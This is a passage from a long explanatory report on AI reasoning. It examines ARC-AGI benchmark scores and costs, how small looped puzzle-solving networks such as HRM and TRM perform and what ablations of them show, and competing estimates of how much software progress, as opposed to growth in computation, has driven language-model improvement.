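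In the same talk, in October 2024, Chollet also argued that a language model mostly retrieves memorised programs and fails when a problem is even slightly unfamiliar. He said developers would have to change direction to get a machine that could work out new methods by itself, because "you cannot purely scale the current approach and get there."

Two months later, an unreleased version of OpenAI's model o3 scored about 88 per cent. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and the model used an enormous amount of computation on each puzzle to reach that score.

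### Scores and prices

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) collects the results up to February 2026. The table uses its figures, except for o3's score and the Gemini 3.1 Pro row, which come from ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but combines several rules in one puzzle and makes brute-force search much harder.

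| Test | System | Score | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, unreleased version | about 88% | $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's system, which uses Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
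| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |

In about a year, from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the price fell roughly 390-fold while the score rose slightly. Vahdati and colleagues warn that most of this fall came from running fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle, so part of the saving may have come from cutting attempts that o3 hadn't needed. But if a newer model does as well with far fewer attempts, each attempt must also be better on average. By Gemini 3.1 Pro, the price was more than 8,000 times lower than o3's.

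Leading models scored about 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when it launched in March 2025. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its newest model scored 95.0 per cent. The usual figure of 100 per cent for humans means only that a panel of people could solve every puzzle between them. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average individual scored 60 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. A preview in July 2025 had six games, and the best system scored 12.58 per cent. The full test, with many more games, came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50 per cent. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached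 30.16 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different companies, while the other used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. Both results used the same model, so the 37-point difference came from software outside the network.

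### What the scores refute

These results refute the idea that systems built by scaling up language models can't solve puzzles like these. They also count against Chollet's claim that such models fail at anything slightly unfamiliar. But they don't show that developers could have succeeded just by training larger models on more text. Vahdati and colleagues credit the progress on ARC-AGI-1 to computation used while answering, when a system can try an idea, check it and try again. Chollet had called for combining language models with search, so he could reasonably say that developers did change direction, while Sutton could say that search and learning had won again.

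Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test, because developers can generate practice puzzles in the same style. The winners of the 2025 contest, who had limited computing power, used hundreds of thousands of these puzzles to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the larger models' advantage comes from better reasoning and how much from this kind of preparation or from leaked puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 had a new format, so the rapid rise in its scores is harder to explain by preparation alone, though developers had six months to study the public games.

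Whether machines solve the puzzles as cheaply as people depends on whether one counts the brain's energy or the person's wages. Suppose a person takes five minutes to solve a puzzle. At 20 watts, the brain uses 1.7 watt-hours, which would cost about $0.0003 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.52 per puzzle, well over a thousand times as much. At a wage of $20 an hour, however, the person's five minutes cost $1.67, about three times as much as the model. Vahdati and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human thinking, but any such ratio depends on how one prices human thinking.

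Price also doesn't measure computation, because it reflects the company's profit or loss and the age of its chips, and leaves out most of what the company spent on training. Counting actions gives a clearer comparison. With the standard harness, Astra still used actions less efficiently than the people in ARC Prize's comparison, and with OpenAI's features it roughly matched them. That is evidence of sample efficiency within a game, but it doesn't account for the text and practice Astra needed beforehand.

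### Do larger models think more economically?

Developers now sell reasoning by the amount of effort. Wei et al. (2026) report in *Exstill* that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average over eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and makes its answers about 2.5 times as long. A larger model might reach the answer sooner and so need less of this extra text.

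In September 2026, Laber, Shafi and colleagues tested this on five models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters (*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*). The Chinese company DeepSeek had made all five by distilling its much larger model R1. The researchers gave the models four simple tasks whose difficulty depends on the length of the input: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The lists and strings had between 2 and 500 items, with 100 examples at each length.

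The chance of a correct answer fell exponentially as the input got longer:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the length of the problem, p₀ is the chance of success on the shortest possible problem, and p∞ is the chance that remains on very long ones, for example by guessing. A higher value of the last constant, ν, means that success falls more slowly as problems get longer. For addition, ν rose from about 26 in the smallest model to about 364 in the largest. If guessing never works, the smallest model's success rate with 100 numbers is about 2 per cent of its rate on the shortest sums, while the largest model's is 76 per cent. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so each extra parameter raised ν by less than the one before.

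Larger models could therefore solve harder problems. But when Laber and colleagues compared the lengths of correct answers, they found no clear sign that larger models needed fewer tokens. Larger models weakly tended to give shorter answers on the odd-or-even task and longer ones on the brackets task. The researchers suggest that a problem may require a certain number of steps, or that developers reward correct answers but not short ones.

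A network does about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so the 70-billion-parameter model does about 47 times as much arithmetic as the smallest one for an answer of the same length. A three-line program could add the 500 numbers correctly every time with 499 additions.

Laber and colleagues caution that the result might not apply to other models or tasks. DeepSeek had also built the five models on two kinds of base network, so they differed in more than size. Other evidence from the same month suggests the opposite. *When2Think* (2026) reports that on school-level maths problems, a model with 32 billion parameters was more accurate than one with 7 billion and used fewer tokens, apparently because the smaller model reasoned at length without making progress. Wei et al. cite Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best coding score of the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 with 76 per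 cent fewer tokens.

Larger models sometimes write shorter answers, but that alone doesn't mean they use less computation. The model with 32 billion parameters does about 4.6 times as much arithmetic per token as the one with 7 billion, so it uses less computation only if its answers are less than 22 per cent as long.

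## How well do small models built for reasoning perform?

The models in Laber's test reason by writing text, so they run their whole network for every token. Since 2025, several groups have built much smaller networks that improve an answer internally and output only the result. Some of them scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than language models of the time with tens of thousands of times as many parameters. These small networks are the most direct evidence on whether reasoning well requires a large model, although most of them can only solve puzzles.

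### A fast module and a slow one

The first small reasoning model to attract wide attention came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) described a network with 27 million parameters, about 1/185,000 of the number Patel gives for the leading models of 2026. They call written step-by-step reasoning "a crutch" because one wrong step can ruin everything after it and a model needs a lot of data to learn to reason this way. They argue that brains can think at length without putting each step into words.

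The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow one, each a small transformer with four layers. Each module keeps a state, which is a set of numbers for every square of the puzzle. To solve a Sudoku, HRM goes through these steps:

1. It converts the puzzle into numbers, x.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using x, its own previous state and the slow module's state.
3. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
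4. After two rounds of steps 2 and 3, the network converts the slow state into a complete answer, with every square filled in at once.
5. Another small part of the network estimates whether to stop or continue. If it continues, steps 2 to 4 start again from the current states, for up to 16 passes.

The updates in steps 2 and 3 are

fast ← F(fast, slow, x)

slow ← S(slow, fast)

where F and S are the two modules. A full run passes through 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers, although the network stores only eight. This is how so few parameters can carry out a long calculation.

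During training, a program compares the answer after each pass with the correct one and adjusts the parameters. The next pass starts from the states the previous pass reached, so the network learns to improve an unfinished answer. It learns when to stop from a reward of 1 for stopping on a correct answer and 0 for stopping on a wrong one.

Adjusting a looped network exactly requires tracing each error back through every update, which uses a lot of memory. HRM's training program instead traces it through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem about networks whose states have stopped changing, and add that a brain probably couldn't replay its whole history to learn.

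"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" reports that its model, HRM, scored 40.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. After training on 1,000 examples of each task, HRM also found the shortest route through 74.5 per cent of a set of large mazes and solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus. The language models tested for comparison solved none of the mazes or Sudokus. The "nearly perfect" Sudoku results in the paper's summary came from a version of HRM trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

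Conventional software can also solve Sudoku efficiently. Wang and colleagues measured the difficulty of their puzzles by running a conventional solver called tdoku, which had to undo an average of 22 guesses per puzzle. HRM's result is interesting because the model learned to solve Sudokus from examples.

### The comparison with a mouse's brain

HRM's two speeds imitate the brain, where some regions respond quickly to details and others combine information over longer periods. Wang and colleagues say that the modules don't correspond to particular brain rhythms, but they did look for a likeness after training. They used a measure called the participation ratio:

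PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ measures how much a network's activity varies in one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if the activity varies in only one direction, and 50 if it varies equally in 50 directions and no others. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in regions that combine information as in regions that handle raw sensation.

In HRM, the slow module's ratio was about 90 and the fast module's was about 30. Both were close to 41 before training, so the difference came from learning. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and it only weakly supports the design. Two parts of a network with different jobs could easily differ in this way, and the comparison can't show that the difference helps HRM reason.

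### What happened when others took HRM apart

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize considers impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which it doesn't consider meaningful progress. ARC Prize expected HRM to score somewhat lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones, and thinks that a model fitted too closely to the public puzzles might have scored 10 per cent or less.

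The testers then ran ablations, changing or removing one part of HRM at a time. When they replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's without any tuning. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain some of the gap.

The outer loop, which feeds each answer back in for another pass, mattered much more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

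HRM also depended on being trained on the worked examples for every puzzle in the test, though never on the answers it would have to give. When the testers left out the 560 other puzzles HRM normally trains on, it still scored 31 per cent on the public set, compared with about 41 per cent for the full version. ARC Prize concludes that training on one puzzle does little to help HRM solve another.

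Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, found that a single eight-layer module solved Sudoku about as accurately as the two four-layer modules. They also noticed that the released program used its learned stopping rule in training but always ran all 16 passes in testing. Letting it stop early raised its Sudoku score from about 55 per cent to more than 90 per cent. They suggest that the extra passes were spoiling correct answers.

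If stopping early accounts for the whole improvement, the original program must have reached the right answer and then lost it on more than a third of the puzzles. That is surprising, because Wang and colleagues found that extra passes improved HRM's Sudoku accuracy. ARC Prize found that passes at test time mattered less than passes in training, but it tested HRM on ARC-AGI, for which Ge and colleagues reported no results. The value of a good stopping rule may therefore depend on the task, though the two critiques agree about the hierarchy.

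A more recent paper, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), found that networks which looped back over their answers did far better on Sudoku than networks which didn't, but that a looped transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM. Rodrigues and Kang also altered HRM's states while it was working. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, and freezing the fast state made almost no difference. In mazes, the developing route was mostly in the fast state. From the fourth pass on, replacing this state with the fast state from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. The modules therefore do different jobs, but those jobs vary with the task, unlike the fixed roles of planner and worker that the brain analogy suggests.

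HRM is small but still hard to explain. Rodrigues and Kang used probes like those that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero. With about 90 per cent accuracy, they could read facts from the network such as whether a row broke the rules of Sudoku. But removing the information the probes relied on hurt performance no more than removing the same amount at random, so the network apparently didn't use the facts in that form to solve the puzzle.

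### What the Tiny Recursive Model removed

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published a network that is simpler than HRM and scores higher. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) argues that HRM's two states need no biological explanation. The slow state, y, is the current answer, and the fast state, z, is the working that led to it. The network needs y to retain its answer and z to retain the steps that produced it.

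The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) therefore uses one network, f, for both jobs:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Only the first sum includes the puzzle, x, and this difference is enough for the network to distinguish the two jobs. TRM goes through this sequence three times and then outputs an answer, and it can repeat the whole process up to 16 times. The network has two layers, compared with four in each of HRM's modules, and the version for ARC-AGI has about 7 million parameters.

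TRM's biggest change was to drop HRM's training shortcut. The shortcut relies on a theorem that applies only once the states have settled, and Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM's states were still changing when the program used it. TRM instead traces errors back through a whole sequence of seven updates. The table shows results on the hard Sudokus for the full model and for versions with one feature changed.

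| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| TRM with fewer loops | 73.7% |
| TRM with attention, the usual way a transformer combines information | 74.7% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer loops | 79.5% |
| TRM without averaging its parameters over recent training steps | 79.9% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |

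Putting the shortcut back removes nearly all of TRM's advantage. Wang and colleagues had defended the shortcut partly because it seemed closer to how brains learn, but at least in this case, the more brain-like choice made the network worse.

Fewer layers helped because the network had only 1,000 puzzles to learn from. With more layers, it fitted those puzzles too closely and did worse on new ones. Smaller networks may not be better when data is plentiful. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that looping a small network beats using a larger, deeper one because looping reduces this overfitting, but has no theory to explain it.

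TRM scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Training for these puzzles took four H100 chips about three days, or about 288 chip-hours. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, records that TRM won first prize for papers.

However, TRM is a method for building specialised networks, each of which has to be trained separately on its own type of puzzle. The version without attention did best on Sudoku but solved none of the mazes. A version with attention solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes but only 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus.

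### A thousand votes and a puzzle number

To answer an ARC-AGI puzzle, TRM's program makes 1,000 versions of it by rotating, reflecting, shifting or recolouring it, solves each one, reverses the changes and chooses the most common answer. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, measured how much the voting contributes, using a copy of TRM that ARC Prize had trained to check the published results. With voting, the copy's first choice was right on 40 per cent of 400 public puzzles, compared with 29.25 per cent for one attempt at the original puzzle.

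They also recorded the answer after each round of looping. Accuracy was 38.25 per cent after the first round and 40.5 per cent after the last, so the later rounds added little. This fits ARC Prize's finding that HRM's loop matters mostly in training. It also means TRM's ARC-AGI results aren't good evidence of long chains of internal reasoning.

When HRM and TRM answer a puzzle, they receive the new grid and the puzzle's identification number, but not its worked examples. They must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or random number, its score fell from 40 per cent to zero. They suggest that the model uses the number to retrieve a stored procedure for that puzzle. This differs from Block's table of stored replies, because the correct answer was never in the training data. But both models must be trained again before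 they can answer a new puzzle.

The figure of 7 million parameters is also misleading because it leaves out the separate list of 512 values that TRM learns for each version of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and up to 1,000 versions of each, these lists can contain about 490 million values, 70 times the number of parameters in the network itself. TRM needs only one list to answer any one version, but it has to learn and store all of them during training.

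A small network can still do a lot of computation. At full length, TRM runs a grid of 900 squares through 672 layers. Each layer has about 3.5 million parameters, and each parameter takes 2 FLOP per square, so the total is roughly 4×10¹² FLOP, or 4×10¹⁵ for 1,000 votes. By Ostrovsky's estimate, a chatbot could write about 40 short replies with that much computation. A human brain performs as many operations in only four seconds, by Carlsmith's central estimate.

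### One puzzle and no training data

CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), needs even less data. Its 76,000 parameters start from random values for each puzzle, and it learns from that puzzle alone. It solved 20 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle.

The method starts from the idea that the shortest program that prints a whole puzzle, including the missing grid, will probably fill that grid in correctly. To be short, the program has to use whatever rule connects the known grids, and the same rule then determines the missing one. Finding the shortest program would mean searching through an impossible number of candidates, so Liao and Gu consider only programs of one form. These use a neural network to turn random numbers into coloured grids. Training adjusts the network and its input to minimise

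KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, 1)) + cross-entropy of the known grids

The first term measures how much information the input must carry to steer the network towards this particular puzzle. The second measures how much more information is needed to correct any wrong squares in the known grids. Together they approximate the program's length, if one treats the rest of it as fixed. The formula leaves out the missing grid, so the network can fill it with whatever its short description implies.

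In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right. After training, nearly all the information in the network's input was in four small tables. In them, Liao and Gu found the positions of the dividing lines and a list matching each direction to a colour. These tables are much closer to a stated rule than anything researchers have extracted from HRM.

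CompressARC also illustrates what the unbounded-first strategy can achieve, since it approximates an ideal closely related to the one behind Hutter's AIXI. Its result gives some support to Baum's claim that a short description captures real structure.

But Liao and Gu designed the network by hand for this kind of puzzle. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles as equivalent, and has built-in operations for moving a shape by one square or extending a line. They improved this design using what they learned from the public training puzzles, though the network itself didn't train on them. Brooks's accounting would include that work in the total effort, and Chollet's formula would count it as built-in knowledge. An ordinary image network trained under the same limits solved only 0.75 per cent of the puzzles. A brute-force search through hand-written rules has solved 40 per cent, though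 on a different set of puzzles.

### A small model that reads the examples

Pathway, an AI company, tried to remove the need to train on each new puzzle. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model that reads a puzzle's worked examples one at a time and updates a memory as it goes. It then works on the new grid in repeated internal steps, as HRM does, while its parameters stay fixed. This is closer to how a person approaches an unfamiliar puzzle.

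Pathway reports that its BDH-CQ model scored 29.5 per cent on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low effort setting, scored 34.2 per cent at about $0.008 per puzzle after a price cut. BDH-CQ would therefore cost about one-eleventh as much for a slightly lower score.

That ratio is uncertain because the $0.0007 covers 0.85 seconds on a rented chip, while Luna's figure is the price OpenAI charges customers. The paper also gives $0.00265 a puzzle for a run with the same score, which would make BDH-CQ only about three times cheaper. Neither figure includes the cost of training. ARC Prize verifies scores on hidden puzzles, where HRM did about nine points worse than on public ones. Evaluators at Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the 29.5 per cent score without access to the model's parameters, but they are co-authors of the paper. The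 exact design remains secret, so other laboratories can't rebuild the model from the paper.

Engdahl and colleagues are more open about what the model can't do. They generated new puzzles that made one thing harder at a time. When the worked examples showed two to four bars sorted by height, BDH-CQ could usually sort five, but with eight it got only one of 24 answers right. Adding an example with eight bars raised its score on a similar set from none to 13 out of 24. In another test, the number of markers in a grid showed how far to move a shape, so a person who understood the rule would only need to count them. The model solved 12 of 40 puzzles when an example had used the same number of markers, and none of 120 when no example had.

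The model can also apply a rule correctly to one grid and then fail on another. On ConceptARC, a related collection with three new grids per puzzle, it solved only one or two of the three grids in 52 of 160 puzzles. ConceptARC was in its training data, so these results are more likely to overstate its ability than to understate it.

### How much a puzzle score is worth

The table uses the developers' scores, except for HRM's hidden-puzzle result.

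| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | What it learns from before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% public, 32% hidden | The test puzzles' worked examples, and other puzzles |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% public | The test puzzles' worked examples, and other puzzles |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% public | Only the puzzle it is solving |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% public | Other puzzles of the same kind |

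HRM and TRM looked strong in 2025 partly because of the language models people compared them with. TRM beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37 per cent, but Jolicoeur-Martineau's own table lists Grok 4 at 66.7 per cent. HRM also cost ARC Prize $1.48 a puzzle, almost three times the price of the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scored a third as high. However, HRM's price includes its training, while Gemini's excludes most of its training.

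The comparison also leaves out the systems' other abilities. A language model can use the same parameters to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, write a letter, explain a proof or fix a program, while HRM, TRM and CompressARC can't read a question. Specialized systems are often smaller than general ones, so these small puzzle solvers provide little evidence about how small a general reasoner could be. They do show that much of what a large model contains is unnecessary for solving some of these puzzles.

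The small models learn from remarkably little data, and data efficiency is where language models look worst. But the small models get help that people don't need. A person can solve an unfamiliar puzzle without seeing 1,000 recoloured copies of it, and without an engineer telling them beforehand that colours and directions matter.

### Small, looped or brain-like

According to the ablations, HRM succeeded mainly because of repeated refinement, practice on many altered copies of each puzzle, and training on the examples supplied with the test puzzles. Dividing the model into fast and slow modules added little, and replacing its brain-like training shortcut helped a lot. Small size helped when data was scarce, but looping let a small network do the work of a deep one.

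HRM's looping has a parallel in the brain, which sends signals repeatedly through the same circuits, and Wang and colleagues list the brain's feedback connections among their inspirations. But an engineer could also arrive at looping just by wanting to reuse parameters. ARC Prize notes that HRM's loop resembles an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, which also refines its answer repeatedly and learns when to stop.

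A group at Graz University of Technology has followed the brain more closely. In *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (2024), Christoph Stöckl, Yukun Yang and Wolfgang Maass describe a network that explores an environment and learns to predict what each action will do. It represents every situation as a point, s, and every action as a movement, v, so that

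next situation ≈ s + v

The network plans by comparing the available actions and picking the one that moves it most directly from its current situation toward the goal. Each connection adjusts using only nearby signals, as neurons seem to do, so the network doesn't have to trace errors back through many layers. It can find short routes through a map it has explored, including routes to goals it hasn't practised. The biology matters here because it supplies the learning rule. But finding a route on a known map is much easier than working out an unfamiliar rule, so the result doesn't show that the method is enough for reasoning.

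Researchers have begun to try looped designs on language. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) adapts TRM to refine its internal state before predicting each token. HRM's developers have also built a language model, HRM-Text, which Engdahl and colleagues say achieves strong results in reading, mathematics and general knowledge. When the developers moved from puzzles to text, they scaled the design up to a billion parameters, 37 times as many as HRM has.

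## Can gains in software be told apart from gains in hardware?

HRM-Text differs from HRM in both size and training data, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. The same problem applies to nearly every leading model, because developers improve their methods and buy more computation at the same time.

The most direct way to separate software gains from hardware gains is to run old software on new machines and new software on old ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider. They tested SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers running on computers from 2019, so better software had helped about as much as better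 hardware over those 20 years.

In 2022, Karpathy tested the effect of better software by rebuilding a network that Yann LeCun's team had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept it the same size but trained it with modern techniques, and it made 60 per cent fewer errors. Nobody has done the reverse test for language models, which would mean training a design from 2012 with as much computation as a leading model gets today, so researchers have to estimate the result.

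### How researchers measure progress in software

Suppose an older method needs 10²¹ FLOP of training to predict text with a certain accuracy, and a newer one needs 2×10²⁰. The newer method's compute-equivalent gain is five, because the older one needs five times as much computation to match it. "Method" usually includes the training data, so choosing better text counts as a gain in software.

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like a larger model and more text:

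effective size = N × e^(at)

effective data = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b measure how fast methods improve. The fit implies that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, it fell by a factor of 22,000, or about 14 halvings. The computation developers used grew about a million-fold, or 20 doublings, through better chips and bigger budgets. On this estimate, software contributed substantially, but less than the growth in computation.

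Two later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one scale of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at MIRI, examines how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the training computation needed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
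| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold (2 to 6) | Accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6-fold (1 to 50) | Scores of leading models on many tests, leaving out distilled models |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | The least computation that reached a given score, 2023–2025, including distilled models |

### Why the estimates differ

The MIRI figure is higher partly because catching up is easier than leading. A later developer knows that the goal is possible, may know roughly how someone reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The figure also includes gains from training after the main run, such as training in reasoning. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that this later training can move computation from training to inference without reducing the total, and that developers are more likely to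 have trained newer models for the tests.

The method is also very sensitive to individual models. The researcher draws a separate line for each level of capability, and the lines imply yearly gains from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The median is 16-fold, and an average weighted by his judgement is about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

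The Epoch paper first estimates how much capability rises with computation when methods stay the same, using three families of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. The first two families imply that better software cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of four to five each year, but the third implies a factor of 20. If extra computation raises capability only a little, more of the improvement must come from better software, so the result depends heavily on this estimate.

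Ho's lower figure has a different weakness. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose their budgets partly according to how good their methods are. A laboratory with an unusually good method might train an unusually large model. The formula has no measure of the method's quality, so it may attribute the result to the wrong cause. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls the objection potentially devastating. His best guess for all kinds of training is still about 10-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

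Even estimates that agree may not support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months: Ho's, a guess by Amodei, and one based on the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The last measures a fall in the price of using a model, which isn't the same as a fall in the computation needed to train it.

Which route reaches human-level reasoning first depends more on progress at the leading edge than on catching up, and the evidence supports leading-edge progress of at most several-fold a year. The faster catch-up figures are more relevant to how soon afterwards a smaller computer could do the same thing.

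### Better data or better designs?

A reduction in the computation needed for training may come from better text rather than a better learning algorithm. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models that combined public model designs and public training text from different years, then scoring them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing 2019 text with 2025 text cut the computation needed 12-fold, while the same change in design cut it 3.7-fold.

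Making both changes saved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two separate savings would give about 44-fold, which exaggerates the total because the improvements overlapped.

Better filtering of training text helps a model learn more from each word, but the learning algorithm may be no better. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics and code. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still has better knowledge of obscure forum posts from 2008, which no test measures. If he's right, part of the measured progress comes from choosing text that suits the tests. Such progress is useful to developers, but it is weak evidence of a more efficient way to reason.

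Patel and Han caution that their models were tiny. Careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which has room for mediocre text as well as good. Many design changes are also meant to stop very large training runs from failing, which their experiment can't measure.

### Savings that grow with the budget

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the improvements behind Ho's 22,000-fold saving. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most replacements increased the computation by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the transformer itself, reduced computation 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced.

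The researchers then trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM's error fell more slowly as computation increased. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to a typical large budget of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Saving at a 2023 budget |
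|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Balancing size and text as Chinchilla did | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Counted in doublings, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total saving, and each saves more as the compute budget grows. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold. Chips following Moore's law, the old trend of doubling every two years, would have improved more than that over the decade.

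These totals are very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extend that curve about 100,000-fold. If the gap between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to nearly 36,000. LSTMs might also scale better with different settings. In all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the saving.

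Earlier work on images supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computation needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy in labelling pictures halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88 per cent halved about every three weeks. The rate of progress depended on how accurate the network had to be.

The measured gain in software efficiency can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. The series appears to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Since the design never changes, the apparent progress comes entirely from using more computing power.

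*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme formula to show what this could mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the software and T is the training computation. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A further does nothing until T increases. In a case like this, software has no fixed share of the gain, because each improvement depends on the other.

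### Two methods with different slopes

A simplified example shows how a small test can miss a large advantage. Suppose an old and a new method do equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Count only the error that a perfect predictor could avoid, and call it 1 at that point. With the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and transformers, the errors at a budget of C are

old = (C/10¹⁶)^(−0.067)

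new = (C/10¹⁶)^(−0.093)

Because 0.093 is 1.388 times 0.067, the old method needs (C/10¹⁶)^0.388 times as much computation to match the new one.

| Budget for the new method (FLOP) | Old method's error | New method's error | Computation the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
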